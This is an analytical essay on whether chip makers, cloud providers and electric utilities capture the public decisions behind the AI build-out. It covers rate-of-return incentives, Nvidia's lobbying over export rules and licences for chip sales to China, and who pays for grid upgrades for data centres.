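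Lawmakers can remove much of this advantage by exempting small companies. California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models above a very high computing threshold, so a start-up avoids the costs of those duties until it is no longer small. Anthropic supported SB 53 before it passed, but given those thresholds, it could hardly have expected the law to keep start-ups out. It might still have hoped to impose costs on large rivals that were spending less on safety. A company can have a motive to support rules that shut out competitors, but this depends on the text of each rule.

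### Utilities

The best-developed theory of an industry's incentives concerns electric utilities. A state commission lets an investor-owned utility charge enough to cover its operating costs, the depreciation of its equipment, and a return on its rate base, which is the invested capital it has not yet recovered from customers.

Call the rate base *K*, the return the commission allows *s*, and the return investors require, or cost of capital, *r*. Each year customers pay the utility a return of *sK*. Investors needed only *rK* to put up the money. The gain above the cost of capital is therefore:

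(*s* − *r*)*K*

When *s* is greater than *r*, every dollar the utility adds to its rate base increases this gain. Money spent on fuel, repairs or paying customers to use less electricity at busy times doesn't increase it, because the utility recovers these operating costs but earns no return on them.

The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson worked out the consequences in 1962. In their model, a monopoly chooses how much capital *K* and labour *L* to use. Its profit is *R* − *wL* − *rK*, where *R* is revenue and *w* is the wage. The regulator caps its return on capital, (*R* − *wL*)/*K*, at *s*. If the cap binds, then *R* − *wL* = *sK*, and profit becomes (*s* − *r*)*K*, as above. The firm behaves as if capital cost *r* − λ(*s* − *r*)/(1 − λ), where λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the cap restricts it. That is less than *r*, so the firm uses more capital and less labour than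 would minimise the cost of the electricity it sells. Economists call this the Averch-Johnson effect.

For example, suppose a utility needs to serve a cluster of data centres and can build $5 billion of new plant. If *s* is 10% and *r* is 8%, the plant earns shareholders $100 million a year above the cost of capital, at least until depreciation shrinks the rate base. Now suppose the utility could serve the same demand with $2 billion of grid upgrades, plus $300 million a year in payments to large customers who cut their use at peak times. With equipment that lasts 40 years, and leaving out fuel, staff and tax, the first year would look like this:

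| | $5 billion of plant | $2 billion of upgrades plus payments |
|---|---|---|
| Return on the rate base, at 10% | $500 million | $200 million |
| Depreciation | $125 million | $50 million |
| Payments to flexible customers | none | $300 million |
| Total cost to customers | $625 million | $550 million |
| Shareholders' gain above the cost of capital | $100 million | $40 million |

The upgrades would save customers $75 million a year, but shareholders would be $60 million better off with the plant. Martin argues in *You're Paying Big Tech's Power Bill* that utilities are making this kind of choice, proposing big power stations and transmission projects when newer technology could get more out of the existing grid.

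The two-point gap in this example is on the large side. In *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*, Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025) used four decades of price reviews at major American electricity and gas utilities to estimate how far approved returns exceed the cost of capital. They found that the approved return on equity, the shareholders' part of the capital, exceeded its true cost by one to five percentage points over the past three decades, depending on the assumptions. Equity is usually about half of a utility's capital, and commissions tend to set the return on debt, the other half, close to its cost. A two-point gap on the whole rate base therefore implies a gap of about four points on equity. If the gap on equity were one point, the same $5 billion plant would yield only $25 million a year above the cost of capital.

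Economists disagree about how strongly the effect shows up in practice. In *Regulation and Efficiency in the Electric Utility Industry* (1974), Courville compared power plants and considered the effect "strongly confirmed". *A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism* (1987) listed four studies that had found utilities using too much capital. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis note that later reviewers still thought the evidence weak overall, but their own results support the effect. They estimate that a utility's capital grows by 3% to 4% when the approved return on equity rises by one percentage point relative to the cost of equity.

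The studies that found an effect differ on its direction. Petersen (1975), in *An Empirical Test of Regulatory Effects*, found that costs rose as the allowed return came closer to the cost of capital. Averch and Johnson's full model predicts this, because under a tighter cap a monopoly needs more capital to justify the same revenue. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found roughly the reverse, with utilities investing more when the gap between the allowed return and the cost of capital was wider. Both results suggest that the allowed return affects investment, but a commission would expect a cut to increase investment based on the first result and reduce it based on the second.

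Two risks weaken the effect. The formula assumes that *s* will stay above *r* throughout the plant's life, and neither number is certain decades ahead. By one market measure, American utilities earned less than their cost of capital between 1979 and 1982, so a new plant would have made shareholders worse off. A commission can also disallow spending it considers wasteful. If it refused to let the utility recover $1 billion of the $5 billion plant, shareholders would lose as much as they had hoped to gain in ten years.

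Delays between price reviews also tend to restrain spending. Until the next review, a utility with fixed prices keeps whatever it saves and often earns nothing on newly built equipment. But utilities have some control over the delay. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that utilities waited longer between reviews when their existing return was favourable. As a result, approved returns rose quickly when the cost of capital rose but fell slowly when it dropped.

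The most important limitation for the data-centre build-out is that the extra capital seems to have gone mainly into local distribution grids, with less sign of an effect on the power plants and transmission lines that very large data centres need. The overinvestment was also a small part of what customers lost. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimate the excess cost at about $7 billion a year on average, most of it from the high return itself, which customers would have paid even if the utilities had built nothing extra.

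Utilities also gain from predicting growth. *Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe, 2025) argues that optimistic forecasts are partly meant to attract investors, who expect new capital spending to bring profits. In Texas, the utility Oncor announced 82 gigawatts of potential data-centre demand, about as much as the whole Texas market used at its 2024 peak. Not all of that will be built. A data-centre company in a hurry may ask several utilities to connect the same project, and each can count it.

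### Where their interests clash

These industries often want opposite things:

| Choice | Who tends to gain | Who tends to lose |
|---|---|---|
| High chip prices | Nvidia | Cloud providers and AI developers |
| Scarce electricity | Independent producers with existing plants | Cloud providers and other electricity users |
| New power plants in the rate base | Utilities | Independent producers, which then sell at lower prices |
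| First call on chips for American buyers | American cloud providers | Chip makers with customers abroad |
| Easy switching between clouds | AI developers and smaller clouds | AWS and Microsoft |

Nvidia and some of the large cloud companies disagreed over the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips. Cloud providers are also in conflict with each other. The CMA found that Microsoft charged AWS and Google more for some of its software than it charged some of its own cloud customers for the same products. Power companies disagree too, because independent producers earn more when electricity is scarce, including from auctions that pay plants to be available, while regulated utilities earn more by building infrastructure.

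Even where a conflict exists, it may be smaller than it looks. Cloud providers want cheap electricity, but getting it soon usually matters more to them. Suppose a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 billion, including chips, and runs all year on power at $60 per megawatt-hour. Its annual electricity bill is about $526 million. If the company has already bought everything and is waiting for a grid connection, the idle equipment costs it about $333 million a month at an 8% cost of capital, so a seven-week delay costs about as much as a year's electricity. The company might agree to a higher price in return for a faster connection, which would also suit the utility. The two could then campaign together for rapid construction and argue about the price afterwards.

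More efficient AI could set chip makers against their customers. If a developer finds a way to do each task with half the compute, it saves money, but its suppliers sell less unless lower prices lead people to use at least twice as much AI. The outcome depends on how sensitive demand is to price, which economists call elasticity. Suppose the price of a task falls by half along with the compute it needs. With an elasticity of 0.5, use grows by about 41%, and total compute falls by about 29%. With an elasticity of 1.5, use grows to about 2.8 times its old level, and total compute rises by about 41%.

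In January 2025 investors briefly seemed to expect compute use to fall. Reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a capable model cheaply cut Nvidia's market value by almost $600 billion in a day. Martin and Peskoe pointed out soon afterwards that cheaper AI could also increase demand for power. Nvidia's quarterly revenue has since nearly tripled. That fits the case in which demand for compute grows strongly as AI gets cheaper, but better models and heavy new investment could have produced the same growth.

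### Does demand explain the build-out?

Someone sceptical of capture could accept all these motives and still argue that they explain very little, because companies are building data centres to meet customers' demand for compute. On this view, suppliers' profits result from the boom rather than cause it. Microsoft's finance chief says that demand exceeds supply, and Nvidia could hardly keep three-quarters of its revenue as gross profit if buyers were reluctant. British spending on cloud services had been growing by nearly 30% a year since 2020, well before ChatGPT appeared.

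This mostly explains why so much is being built. But demand depends on price, and public decisions affect the price. A tax exemption or a cheap grid connection makes some projects worthwhile that otherwise wouldn't be. Suppliers also finance part of the demand, as Nvidia and Microsoft did with Anthropic, although outsiders can't say how much smaller the orders would have been without that money.

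Strong demand also does not determine the other priorities, such as who pays for a new power line. The Commerce Department cannot judge whether selling to China is safe from the number of willing buyers there. If anything, strong demand makes these decisions more important, because each favourable one applies to more sales.

### What a motive can prove

Chip makers, cloud providers and utilities all have a lot to gain or lose from particular public decisions. So do AI developers when the decision concerns compute, but the case that they profit from strict safety rules is much weaker.

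An investigator can use a motive to decide where to look, but not to answer any of the four questions in the capture test. A utility that stands to make $100 million a year from a plant has the same incentive whether or not the region needs the plant.

Even a measured link between profits and decisions doesn't establish the cause. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that commissions approved returns above the cost of capital for decades, which is what utilities would have wanted. They consider capture a possible reason, but also find signs of simpler ones. Commissions often have too few staff with financial expertise, and they tend to round returns to whole numbers, even though a fraction of a percentage point can cost customers millions of dollars. Returns were lower in cases that the parties fought all the way to a ruling. That could mean tougher regulators get better results for customers,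 or that those cases were different to begin with.

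## Chip makers and the rules on exports to China

Nvidia's campaign to keep selling AI chips to China is the best-documented attempt by any of these industries to change a public decision. Congressional committees have questioned its executives, former officials have talked to reporters, and the relevant rules and bills are public. Nvidia got most of what it wanted between July 2025 and January 2026, but by early December 2026 it was about to lose a major vote in Congress.

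### The GAIN AI Act

The United States first restricted Nvidia's sales to China in 2022, citing military uses of AI. The export controls apply to chips above a set level of performance, so Nvidia designed weaker ones for the Chinese market, including the H20. In April 2025 the Commerce Department restricted the H20 too, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion. Three months later officials assured the company that they would grant licences, S&P Global reported. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to object.

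Nvidia had begun to lobby much harder that year. It spent close to $1 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2025, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months*, while a year earlier it had paid two lobbying firms $80,000 each. But that July the Commerce Department also lifted restrictions on chip-design software, which Nvidia doesn't sell, while the American and Chinese governments were negotiating over trade. The H20 decision may have been part of those negotiations.

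The next fight was over the GAIN AI Act, a bill sponsored by the Republican senator Jim Banks that would have required chip makers to serve American buyers before selling advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. Supporters argued that it would relieve shortages at home because exporters would have to show that no American orders were waiting, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025). Microsoft backed the bill publicly, and The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's cloud division had privately told Senate staff that it did too. The bill would have moved both companies up the queue for chips. Nvidia said there was no problem to fix because it never kept American customers waiting in order to serve foreign ones.

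In October 2025 the Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the bill that sets military policy. Congress passes this bill every year, so members try to attach proposals that might not pass alone. Leaders of the two chambers then negotiate a final text, mostly in private. During the November negotiations, White House officials pressed them to leave the GAIN AI Act out. Axios' *Scoop* (2025), citing four sources, reported that David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, had started that effort. The final text in December did not include the act.

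A year later, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) described the same episode as a lobbying effort led by Nvidia and backed by the White House. Axios had described Sacks as leading it. Both accounts could be true, since Nvidia and Sacks may have led different parts of the effort, but neither establishes whether White House officials would have opposed the bill without Nvidia.

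### Permission to sell the H200

On 3 December 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump and, separately, Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export-control bills. Fortune (2025) reported that the company wanted permission to sell some of its more powerful chips to China. Huang said he supported export controls, but that offering Chinese buyers only weakened chips would drive them away without slowing Beijing, according to The Business Standard's *Nvidia chief courts Republicans amid debate over accelerating AI competition*.

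Five days later Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20 by the performance measure in the export rules. Blackwell, the next generation, remained off limits.

The Commerce Department published the new rule in the Federal Register on 15 January 2026. Until then its officials had started from a presumption that they would refuse such licences. They would now judge applications case by case for chips below two ceilings, one on processing performance and one on the speed of the chip's memory. The H200 falls below both. The exporter also had to meet several conditions:

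- American buyers have enough supply, and production for China does not take factory capacity away from them.
- Shipments to China do not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped of the same product to customers in the United States.
- The Chinese buyer screens its own customers, guards against unauthorised remote use and does not use the chips for military purposes.
- An independent laboratory in the United States tests the chips before export.

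The first condition resembles the GAIN AI Act. Congress dropped the principle that Americans should come first, and a few weeks later the department adopted a version of it. This version relies on the exporter's own certification, and officials can rewrite it without a vote.

The testing requirement helped the government collect money. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, so those bound for China now had to pass through the United States, and in January Trump put a 25% tariff on imports of the H200 and similar chips. Charging for the export itself would have been legally awkward. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, notes that the Constitution prohibits taxes on exports and that a statute bars the Commerce Department from charging for export licences. An earlier attempt to collect 15% of H20 sales had raised no money. *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China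 Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026) reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, later testified that the company refused to pay without a legal requirement.

Teter gave that testimony under oath to two House committees on 2 December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority summarised it in *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026). According to the summary, Teter said that early in 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, sent him a draft of the national security conditions for H200 licences. He said he passed the draft to prospective Chinese buyers, including Alibaba and ByteDance, and combined their edits. At Kessler's request, he then joined a call with several US agencies to present the buyers' position. The summary's heading calls the buyers "Chinese Military Companies", but the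 summary offers no evidence that they are military.

The conditions on H200 sales were meant to protect the United States against misuse by the buyers, yet the buyers were editing them. Consulting an industry about draft conditions is ordinary practice, and if the aim was to sell H200s, Kessler needed to know which terms would prevent the sales. Ro Khanna, a Democrat on the China committee, asked Teter about a reported Nvidia proposal to apply some customer checks only to purchases of $1 billion or more. Evans writes that Teter could not recall the final threshold and said closer checks on smaller users might have led cloud companies to reject the terms.

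Teter said that Nvidia shipped a relatively small number of H200s to China before shipments stopped. He could not recall whether the licences required follow-up inspections, and said he had not initiated any.

### The bills of 2026

Members of Congress had meanwhile introduced several more bills. *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times, lists four that lawmakers were promoting in November 2026. A fifth, the SAFE Act, dates from December 2025, and the financial news site Parameter describes its terms.

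| Bill | What it would do | Status on 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Put American buyers ahead of buyers in China and other countries of concern | Dropped from the defence bill in December 2025 |
| SAFE Act | Make the Commerce Department refuse, for 30 months, licences for chips stronger than those it then allowed | Not among the bills in the final House text |
| AI Overwatch Act | Give Congress power over advanced chip exports and block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months | In the final House text |
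| Chip Security Act | Make companies track the location of advanced chips | In the final House text |
| Match Act | Press allies to restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment for China | In the final House text |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department stop Chinese firms from renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad | Not among the bills in the final House text |

The three bills in the final text had a lot of support before any scandal. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced all of them earlier in the year, and the Chip Security Act passed unanimously, according to Bill Foster, one of its sponsors. In July the House passed its first version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). That close vote was on the whole bill, which by then included the AI Overwatch Act (Mills, 2026, *China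 Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*).

Mills also reports that in September Nvidia and its rival AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions. *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a former congressional staff member told Reuters Nvidia was the biggest opponent of the AI Overwatch and Chip Security acts. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group that includes Nvidia, argued that the measures could make American companies less competitive and complicate export policy. The staff member did not mention the Match Act, which would mainly hurt equipment makers such as ASML and could help Nvidia by making it harder for its main Chinese rival, Huawei, to manufacture AI chips.

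In November 2026, news organisations reported that Huang had been in a relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia's chips. US authorities suspect her of spying for China, which Beijing denies. They also suspect Megaspeed of helping divert restricted chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia says it complied with export laws. Huang resigned, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later.

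Support for the bills then grew quickly. The Republican House speaker, Mike Johnson, said a consensus for limits was developing. On 30 November Nvidia announced tighter limits and tracking for its own foreign sales, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. House members questioned Huang for nearly 12 hours the next day. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding the three bills to the defence bill. His was the last approval they needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

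As of 9 December 2026, Congress was expected to pass the final defence bill within days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, said in Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) that Trump would almost have to sign it because he wants the military spending. The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also covers submarines, intelligence, water projects and forests, and a president can't veto the chip provisions without vetoing the whole bill.

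### Does selling chips keep China dependent?

The main alternative explanation to capture is that officials allowed the sales because they thought this was good for the United States. Lutnick said in a television interview in July 2025 that the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Sacks also warned against handing the whole Chinese market to Huawei.

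There is a serious argument for selling Nvidia's chips to China. Software written for them does not run on Huawei's chips without extra work, so a Chinese developer that keeps buying from Nvidia has a reason to stay with Nvidia. Each sale Huawei loses also leaves it with less money for research and less feedback from demanding customers. If Huawei has to serve the whole Chinese market, it may improve faster and then compete with Nvidia abroad. Washington can also threaten to cut off customers who depend on Nvidia. Someone can favour sales for these reasons without caring about Nvidia's profits. On the military risk, Teter testified that he had long seen reports that China's armed forces wanted Nvidia's chips, but little evidence that they used them at scale.

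Opponents reply that computing power is what Chinese AI developers lack most, and that the United States would be supplying it. Much of the disagreement is about how many Chinese chips each American chip would replace. Suppose Nvidia sells 500,000 chips to China, and each one replaces a fraction *s* of an equally powerful Chinese chip. Chinese chip makers then lose 500,000 × *s* sales, and China's total supply rises by 500,000 × (1 − *s*). That increase is 50,000 chips if *s* is 0.9 and 450,000 if *s* is 0.1.

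The value of *s* depends on whether Chinese chip makers are short of customers or factories. Export controls on chipmaking equipment have made advanced factories scarce in China. A company that can already sell every chip it makes loses little when Nvidia returns, so *s* is probably low in the short run. It could rise over several years if these chip makers expected fewer customers and invested less. But Beijing can preserve demand for their chips by discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's, as its regulators were already doing with the H20 in 2025.

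Reuters has reported that Chinese AI companies are trying to rent Nvidia-powered compute outside China before Washington tightens the rules. This suggests that they still prefer Nvidia, which fits the dependence argument. It also suggests that Chinese chip makers can't meet the companies' needs, as opponents say. The H200 policy produced too few sales to test either view.

### Did Nvidia capture the rules?

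The first step in the capture test is to establish what the public interest required. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is a natural standard, since Congress wrote it for export control decisions. It supports controls on exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential in a way that harms American security. But it also directs officials to consider the effect on the economy, and it includes the principle that security depends on American companies being competitive in world markets. Because both sides can cite the Act, there is no agreed answer to what the public interest required for the H200, and without one nobody can say whether the January rule departed from it.

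One part of the decision does look like a departure, because the law's ban on licence fees implies that officials should not sell permission to export. According to the Congressional Research Service, some former officials worry that the government has been trading security decisions for revenue or trade concessions. Teter said that the administration wanted more money for the Treasury from H200 sales. But Nvidia would presumably have preferred no tariff. If revenue distorted the decision, the government was partly pursuing its own interest.

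On the third question, the record is clear that the industry acted. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reported on 1 December 2026 that, apart from Huang's meetings and the work on the licence terms, Teter had helped run a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group on whose board Teter has long sat, conducted it to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China. CBS's sources also said that Teter spoke with government officials, including Lutnick, several times a day. The association represents many chip companies, so the total isn't Nvidia's alone. It is also tiny next to what was at stake, equal to about twelve minutes of Nvidia's current revenue. Neither the amount spent nor the phone calls show what the lobbying achieved.

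It is unclear whether officials would have decided the same way without the lobbying. The H200 announcement came five days after Huang met with Trump, but that is weak evidence that lobbying changed the decision, because a company often gets a meeting once a decision is already close. Lutnick's change of position is better evidence. At his confirmation hearing in January 2025, he complained that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used Nvidia's chips to compete with the United States and said this had to end. Six months later, he was arguing for selling China enough chips to keep it dependent on them.

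Lutnick changed his position during months of heavy lobbying by Nvidia. During the same months, he joined the cabinet, took direction from a president who wanted a trade deal, and learned how much harm China could do by withholding rare earths. He may also have come to believe the argument sincerely after hearing it from Huang, who had been making it publicly. That would fit James Kwak's idea of cultural capture, but it would also fit an official being persuaded by a good argument.

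Other decisions suggest Nvidia's influence had limits. The same administration restricted the H20 at great cost to the company, refused to allow Blackwell sales and imposed the tariff. White House officials also had their own reason to oppose the GAIN AI Act, because presidents rarely want Congress to write into law terms they could trade away in negotiations.

The licence conditions are more likely to provide an answer than the rule is. An investigator who had Kessler's draft, the Chinese buyers' edits and the final licences could see which protections were removed and who asked for the change. If the draft included a customer check, but the buyers struck it out and the final licence omitted it, it would be hard to deny that the industry was responsible for that change. The investigator would still have to show that the check was worth having.

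### Smuggling cases at the Commerce Department

A company that fails to change a rule may still benefit if nobody enforces it. Capture of enforcement is harder to see than capture of rules, because officials publish new rules but usually don't announce when they drop a case.

Enforcement of the export rules is in some ways easier to judge than the rules themselves. People disagree about whether the H200 should go to China, but hardly anyone argues that the public benefits when smugglers of banned chips go free. If officials dropped sound smuggling cases, the first two questions of the capture test would have fairly clear answers.

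CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (3 December 2026) reported that dozens of Commerce Department investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China nearly stopped in 2025, according to the passage quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). "Cases died inside Commerce," a former official said. Investigators grew so frustrated with interference from Lutnick and others that they began taking cases to the FBI.

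Lutnick's spokesperson called the allegations "completely false" (Raw Story, *Lutnick in hot water as new details emerge*, 2026). Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department was not investigating Lutnick (EconoTimes, *Blanche Denies Justice Department Probe Into Lutnick Over Nvidia Export Controls*, 2026). Lutnick was due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December.

The former officials could be right about the interference but wrong about the reason for it. In November some former employees had described Lutnick's department as a place of "chaos" and "micromanaging", in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*. A badly run office can lose cases without any pressure from industry. Diplomacy is another possible reason. In November 2025 the administration agreed to suspend an expansion of its trade blacklist as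 part of a truce with Beijing, and lawmakers have criticised it for refusing to add dozens of Chinese companies to the list. Officials trying to protect a truce might also have wanted fewer smuggling cases.

There is less evidence that Nvidia acted on enforcement than on the rules, and the clearest example is an approach to officials that seems to have failed. According to the House Republicans' summary, Teter learned in 2025 that Huang and other Nvidia executives had met the Megaspeed executive and a Megaspeed lawyer to discuss a Singaporean investigation. Teter understood that colleagues wanted him to find out what was going on. He raised the matter with Kessler, who directed him to the enforcement officials, and he asked them about their own investigation of Megaspeed. They replied that sharing information about an open case would be "highly unusual". A company's lawyer could ask that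 question to protect a customer, or to learn whether the company should stop selling to it.

Accounts also differ on when Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. According to the Commerce and Justice departments, it barred the firm as a customer in June 2025, the same month that officials from the United States and Singapore carried out an inspection there. Teter could not recall that, and said he ordered a block in October, after an Nvidia team failed to complete a physical check at a site in Malaysia. He also indicated that Nvidia may not have told the manufacturers that distribute its products in Southeast Asia about the block. Teter oversees legal work, lobbying and compliance at Nvidia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Faces US Congress as CEO Deflects Scrutiny* (2026). He is therefore responsible both for stopping improper sales and for lobbying for the freedom to sell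 more.

The charge that chip makers have captured enforcement of the export rules is serious but unproven on present evidence. If it is true, the capture would be weak in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because even badly enforced controls would still have kept Nvidia from openly selling Blackwell chips to China.

### What the reversal corrected

Congress now seems likely to overrule a company that defeated a similar measure at the same stage a year earlier. That counts against P5, the premise that nobody corrects the result, at least for the export rules.

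How much this counts depends on whether the bills would have succeeded without the scandal. They had already passed committee and were in the Senate's package of additions to the defence bill when the story broke. But the GAIN AI Act had also come close before White House officials helped to remove it. On 10 November Chris MacKenzie, a spokesman for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours the bills, said White House support was the remaining hurdle. He thought that backing Nvidia against Congress would now damage the White House politically. If he is right, the scandal deprived Nvidia of its most useful ally when it needed one. Congress could have corrected the policy earlier, but it may have needed a chance event like the scandal to act.

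The correction is also partial. The AI Overwatch Act's ban would cover Blackwell-class chips, which the administration was already keeping from China. The H200, which is a generation older, would remain open to case-by-case licensing. Nvidia already excludes data-centre revenue from China from its sales forecast, so it would lose possible future sales more than current income. Nvidia's defeat also doesn't prove that Congress has chosen the better policy. If Lutnick and Sacks were right about dependence, the new law could help Huawei.

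Nvidia's commercial rivals did not offset its influence. The bill that Microsoft and Amazon supported in 2025 failed, even though they are two of the most powerful companies in the country.

In enforcement, the investigators who took their cases to the FBI acted as a check, and federal prosecutors brought chip-smuggling indictments in 2025. Reuters reports that Huang and Nvidia had maintained until then that no such smuggling existed. But the check depended on individual officials' willingness to bypass their own department. Their complaints also took more than a year to reach the public, and any chips smuggled in the meantime are unlikely to be recovered.

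## Electricity companies and who pays for new power

A handful of officials in Washington set export rules for AI chips, but dozens of state commissions, a federal commission and several grid operators decide who pays for the power plants and lines that data centres need. They do so mostly in technical cases that few people follow, where a company with good lawyers and better data than anyone else has an obvious advantage. But a fair division of the cost is hard to define, so a household that pays more because of data centres is not necessarily the victim of capture.

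### How a utility's costs become prices

A regulated price starts with a rate case, in which a utility asks its state commission to approve new prices. The utility files its accounts and adds up the costs and return it wants customers to cover for a year. It then proposes how to divide that total among customer classes, usually residential, commercial and industrial, and offers each class a standard set of prices and terms, called a tariff. Other parties can contest the figures before the commission decides.

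Commissions generally try to make each class of customers pay the costs it causes, a principle known as cost causation. Households usually pay the most per unit of electricity because a utility needs many miles of local wire to sell each of them a little power, while a factory takes a lot of power from one high-voltage connection. But much of the grid serves everybody, and no measurement can settle how to divide the cost of a shared substation. Martin and Peskoe quote a pioneer of utility economics on the "notorious disagreements among the experts" about how to divide such costs. Each group of customers sponsors a study that supports a smaller share for itself.

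Once the commission has fixed the utility's total revenue, any dollar not collected from one class of customers must come from another. The utility can therefore offer a discount to a customer it badly wants without losing revenue, as long as the commission later lets it recover the shortfall from other customers. A data centre is such a customer because serving it adds to the rate base.

### One power line, several possible bills

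Suppose a grid costs its customers $600 million a year. A new data centre will account for a tenth of the new peak demand, and serving it requires a $500 million line. With a 10% return and a 40-year life, the line adds $62.5 million in its first year, bringing the total cost to $662.5 million.

If all customers share the total in proportion to peak demand, the data centre pays a tenth of it, or $66.25 million. Everyone else pays $596.25 million, slightly less than before. They pay for most of a line they didn't need, but the data centre now pays a tenth of the cost of the old grid. If the line costs $1 billion instead, the other customers pay $52.5 million a year more than before. If a million households bear half of that increase, each pays about $26 more a year.

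The commission could instead charge the data centre for the line, on top of its share of the old grid's costs. Or the utility might build the line and the data centre might never open.

| Change in what other customers pay each year | $500 million line | $1 billion line |
|---|---|---|
| All customers share the cost | $3.75 million less | $52.5 million more |
| The data centre pays for the line and its share of the old grid | $60 million less | $60 million less |
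| All customers share the cost, but the data centre never opens | $62.5 million more | $125 million more |

More generally, call the annual cost of the old grid *F*, the annual cost of the new equipment *N* and the data centre's share of demand *s*. Under sharing, the other customers pay (1 − *s*)(*F* + *N*). That is less than *F* only if

*N* < *sF*/(1 − *s*)

In the example, the threshold is about $66.7 million a year. A company that promises lower bills assumes the new equipment will cost less than this, while a critic who predicts higher bills assumes it will cost more. Both can be right about different places. They may also disagree about fairness, since someone who believes in cost causation will want the data centre to pay for its own line even where sharing the cost would leave nobody worse off.

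In *OPC asks federal regulators to expand and clarify 'show cause' order*, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the state's official advocate for residential customers, applies PJM's rules to a 200-megawatt data centre that requires $232 million of new transmission. The transmission costs $36 million in the first year, of which customers other than data centres pay $15 million, or 42%. The calculation covers only the new equipment, so it doesn't show whether those customers are worse off overall.

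### How costs reach other customers

Martin and Peskoe, who study electricity law at Harvard, reviewed nearly 50 state proceedings about prices for data centres. They describe three ways costs can reach other customers.

Forty of the proceedings concerned special contracts, in which a utility negotiates a price with a single large customer. Commissions often approved these in short orders with little analysis. Utilities asked for the terms to be kept confidential, and commissions usually agreed. Few other parties took part, because a special contract doesn't immediately change anyone else's price. If the contract price is too low, other customers won't find out before the next rate case, and probably not then either. Mississippi has gone further and removed its regulators' authority to review contracts between utilities and data centres.

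Martin and Peskoe's best evidence that a utility would exploit such a contract is a case involving Duke Energy and one of its larger customers, which was not a data centre. Facing a cheaper competitor, Duke offered the customer a new deal with a $325 million discount. Internal documents revealed that Duke planned to "shift the cost of the discount" to its other customers. The documents came out only because the competitor sued Duke under antitrust law.

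The division between federal and state regulation can also leave households paying for transmission built partly for data centres. FERC approves the formula that divides the cost of a regional power line among utilities, and each state commission must then let its utilities recover their share from customers. In December 2023 PJM approved $5 billion of transmission projects, citing power plant retirements and data-centre growth, mainly in Virginia. It assigned about half the cost to Virginia's utilities and about a tenth to Maryland's. Maryland's investor-owned utilities charge households an average of 66% of transmission costs. At that rate, Maryland households would pay roughly $330 million of the construction cost. PJM argues that new lines also make the grid more reliable for Maryland, and its formula is meant to estimate that benefit.

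Many utilities base each large customer's grid charges on its use at the hour of highest demand, so a data centre can shrink its share further by cutting its use then. This helps relieve the peak, but it leaves other customers to pay for equipment that the data centre uses the rest of the year.

The third route is co-location, in which a data centre sits beside an existing power plant and buys from it directly. The plant then has less to sell to everyone else, which can raise market prices. The data centre may also avoid some charges for the grid it still relies on as a backup. In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM to write transparent rules for these sites.

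Martin and Peskoe do not measure how much money has moved by any of these routes, and could hardly have done so because the contracts are sealed. They acknowledge that a data centre could be overpaying, though they doubt a utility could attract one that way. A two-page order on a secret contract is good evidence of weak scrutiny, but the price in the contract might still be fair.

### Payment for being available

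In PJM's region, data centres can raise household bills even without a new power line or special contract. PJM runs auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in a future year, on top of what they earn from selling electricity. It estimates peak demand, adds a safety margin and accepts offers from the cheapest upwards until it has enough. Energy Central's *PJM's Latest Capacity Auction* explains that every seller then receives the price of the last offer accepted. These payments are meant to keep open plants that could not survive on electricity sales alone, and to encourage companies to build new ones.

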